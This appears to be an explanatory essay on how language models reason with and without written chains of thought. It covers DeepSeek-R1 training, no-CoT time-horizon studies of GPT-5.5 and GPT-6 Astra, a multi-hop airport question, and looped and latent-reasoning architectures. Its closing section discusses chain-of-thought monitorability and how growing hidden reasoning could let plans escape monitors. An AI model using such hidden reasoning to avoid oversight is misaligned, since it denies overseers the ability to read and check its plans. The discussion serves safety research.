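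This rules out the simple explanation that a model benefits by following a search that a person could check. The tokens might still carry useful information in some other form, because the checker rejected a search at the first illegal step. The task also differs from Karpathy's examples because the answer is a list of moves, so even a model that skips the search gets a new forward pass for every move. The benefit might come from extra computation, or from training that works better when every solution follows a long and familiar kind of text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

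*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be important in producing an answer, and sometimes read like a logical derivation, without faithfully explaining the computation. Whether a model uses what it has written is a separate question, which researchers can test by changing the text.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, altered the written steps of a small model trained on long multiplication. While it was working out 8493 × 7, they changed a written carry from 2 to 4. The model continued from the false carry and got 59,471 instead of 59,451. In most cases it used the written digits in this way, but when multiplying by 1, for example, it tended to copy the number and ignore the altered carry. Removing all the words and leaving only numbers and symbols did little harm, unlike in Wei and colleagues' test on GSM8K, presumably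 because a multiplication has no story to interpret.

Zhu and colleagues also tried making each step bigger. They had the model find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers while recording fewer intermediate results, so that each result took up to three operations to compute from the previous one, instead of one. The model handled results of one or two digits, but its accuracy on longer ones fell almost to zero. Karpathy saw much the same thing when he gave ChatGPT a problem with larger numbers of apples and oranges.

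## Reasoning models, and what models do without written steps

In 2023, users got models to reason step by step by asking in the prompt. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, companies have trained models to do this by default. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good result.

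### How the chains got long

Karpathy's main example in the 2025 video is DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem. A program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was right, and the training compared each score with the rest of the group:

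advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one solution out of four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the normalized score is +1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of the right solution more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a worked solution, and the score does not reward length.

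The average solution grew anyway, from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, while accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that some of the extra length was a side effect of the training formula. The formula divided the penalty for a wrong solution by its length, so each token of a long wrong solution got a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

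In the video, Karpathy says the model uses the extra tokens to try an idea, go back over it and try another approach, because solutions that did this were right more often. He compares this to the thinking a person does before writing up a solution. He doubts that anyone could have written it as a training example, since people don't know which steps will work for the model. When he gives R1 the problem about Emily's apples, it gets $3, checks the arithmetic and then solves the problem again with an equation.

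Karpathy's 2023 remark that a model can't recover from a bad token is now out of date. A reasoning model still can't delete the token, but it can write "wait" and redo the step.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 has a "sweet spot", a length beyond which more reasoning can make it less accurate. It also found that R1 repeatedly returned to approaches it had already explored. A model that is stuck tends to keep writing, so some long chains of reasoning may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

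Stronger models also need fewer tokens for the same result. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. A model that can do more in each forward pass has less to write down, which raises the question of how much it can do with no written steps.

### Three minutes of human work

A June 2026 paper, *Think Fast*, measured this. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, who co-wrote it, summarise it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. ("No-CoT" means answering directly.) *Think Fast* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

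They report the results as a time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit evaluator METR had used for longer tasks. It is the time people need for questions that the model gets right half the time. To find it, the researchers estimate how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, and then fit a curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes on a question, h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half, and k sets how quickly that probability falls as t increases.

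Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models can write out their reasoning and use tools. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues say this is because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. This is good evidence for Karpathy's conclusion, although the two trends come from different kinds of task.

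The three-minute figure is very approximate, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under one minute to about an hour. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated many of the human times, because the researchers had measured times for only some of the benchmarks. Some of the questions also test factual recall, where a model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out.

The researchers also ran a check that doesn't rely on human times, counting the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 can directly answer half of the questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. It can hardly be going through the same steps internally, since o3-mini runs a separate forward pass for each token, one after another. Presumably GPT-5.5 recalls some of the results, does some of the work in parallel and skips a lot of wording.

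### GPT-6 Astra

At the doubling rate that Ward and colleagues found, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has probably passed that already. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the range of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded compared to prior models". These include tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number, so it can't move its reasoning into the answer.

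*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes what happened when researchers ran Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. These are some of the results for short direct answers:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

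Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which makes its horizon hard to calculate. Fitting the curve requires questions long enough for the model to fail, and the suite has too few. The best fit to only the real data from the short-answer tasks is 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the interval. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

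One commenter objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros, and would not be surprised if Astra got 60% on real tasks of two to four hours. That seems fair. The middle estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, so "more than about eight minutes" is safer than any single figure.

Astra also can't be relied on for every question shorter than its 19-minute horizon. Its fitted accuracy falls gradually as questions get longer, from 80% on questions that take people about a minute and a half to about 20% on questions that take three hours.

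A figure of 30 minutes has also circulated. OpenAI's system card instead cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, as suggesting that the horizon may have grown about tenfold. In December the institute published its own figure for maths problems. Astra could directly solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Maths is one of Astra's better subjects, so this figure shouldn't be taken to apply to direct answers in general.

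### The airport question

The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how many of its steps depend on one another. A small test from September 2026 shows this better than the time horizons do. Rohan Subramani suspected that Astra had seen the benchmark problems in training, so he wrote most of the questions himself. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. A model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 30%.

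He then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it:

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

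Both models had instructions to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are a little obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

The test is small and informal. It has 540 samples per model but only 24 prompts, several of them variants of one another, and Subramani gives no error bars. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. A longer question also needs more facts, so a model may fail because it hasn't learned one of them reliably rather than because it has too few layers. It may also sometimes skip a step if it has learned to connect Ulm directly with the Danube.

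The fall to 20% is harder to dismiss, since Einstein's birthplace is not an obscure fact. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra therefore fails at some two-minute questions while solving maths problems that take people half an hour. If a problem takes people a long time because it involves many separate calculations, a network can do them in parallel. It can't do that with the airport question, because it has to know the city before it can recall the airport. Astra's perfect score on chains of ten lookups doesn't fit this explanation well, but looking something up may take fewer layers than recalling a rare fact.

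### More depth without more text

Developers can give a model more serial depth by adding layers, which makes it larger, or by sending its internal states through the same layers again.

A looped transformer does this within a single token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka describes, has 22 layers. After the last one, each token's internal numbers go back to the first layer and pass through all 22 again before the model produces probabilities for the next token. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer network with the parameters of a 22-layer one, which saves memory but very little computation, because the chip still does the work of 44 layers. Another open model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

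The second pass starts with the results of the first, whereas an ordinary transformer has to write a token to carry results into its next pass. The loop also carries far more information than a token could, but in a form that people can't read.

With a fixed number of loops, every token still gets the same number of layers, but some designs let the number vary by token. In the Universal Transformer (2018), a small trained function gives each token a probability of stopping after every pass, and the token stops once these probabilities add up to a set threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a router to set the number of passes for each token. Hard tokens can then get more serial depth than easy ones, so the first claim in Karpathy's argument would not hold for such a model.

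Loops seem to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. Raschka describes experiments in which running the same layers more often improved performance on multi-step maths but barely changed how much information a model could store. In a separate 3.5-billion-parameter model, scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on school maths and coding kept improving with more loops.

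Latent reasoning passes internal states from one position in the text to the next. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the final internal state of a forward pass back into the first layer as the next input, instead of sampling a token. It can repeat this many times before it writes anything. Redwood Research calculates that 1,000 such steps would give 1,000 times the serial depth of one forward pass. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens could do as much serial computation, but people could read the tokens.

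The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 is a less drastic version. It still samples a token but also passes on the final internal state. In a model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without making the answers worse. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

### Is Astra a looped transformer?

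Subramani treats Astra as a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't said so in its launch documents, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra doesn't mention the architecture. The claim goes back to a report in The Information shortly before the release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which sounds like confirmation that Astra uses some looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely but still a rumour.

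Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is compatible with looping, because 60 layers run twice have the same depth as 120 layers run once. But a factor of two seems too little to explain a horizon several times longer, unless the extra depth is unusually useful.

Subramani suggests why it might be. Suppose a network stores facts about chemical elements mostly in its early layers. By the time it has identified the inventor and counted the letters, the calculation may already be past those layers and unable to retrieve the fact. A loop runs the calculation through those layers again, now with the letter count. Two passes through 60 layers could then help more with the airport question than one pass through 120, if the 120-layer network stores the fact too early. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect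 Astra to test it.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes instead that as pretraining improves, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain much, since something specific inside the network must allow the extra steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better after pretraining also do better at direct answers later. That supports Pachocki's explanation, but a correlation across models can't show how much looping helped a single model.

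The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives evidence for both. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that direct answers improve with better text prediction and with some changes to the architecture. There has been a related drop in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals. Redwood Research calls the cause "unclear" but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

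### Why it matters what a model has to write

Karpathy treats written steps as a practical way to get correct answers. AI safety researchers care about them because, if a model can't work out a complicated plan without writing it down, people or other software can read the plan before the model carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for safety, but warn that it may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

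The argument depends on the reasoning being both necessary and honest. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries to keep it honest by rewarding the outcome in training without judging the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He points out that this covers only the abilities a model gains from written reasoning, not what it can do without it.

What a model can do in a direct answer therefore limits what readers can expect to see in its reasoning. Writing before Astra, Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or to notice that it is being tested, but probably not for complex long-term plans. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,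 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
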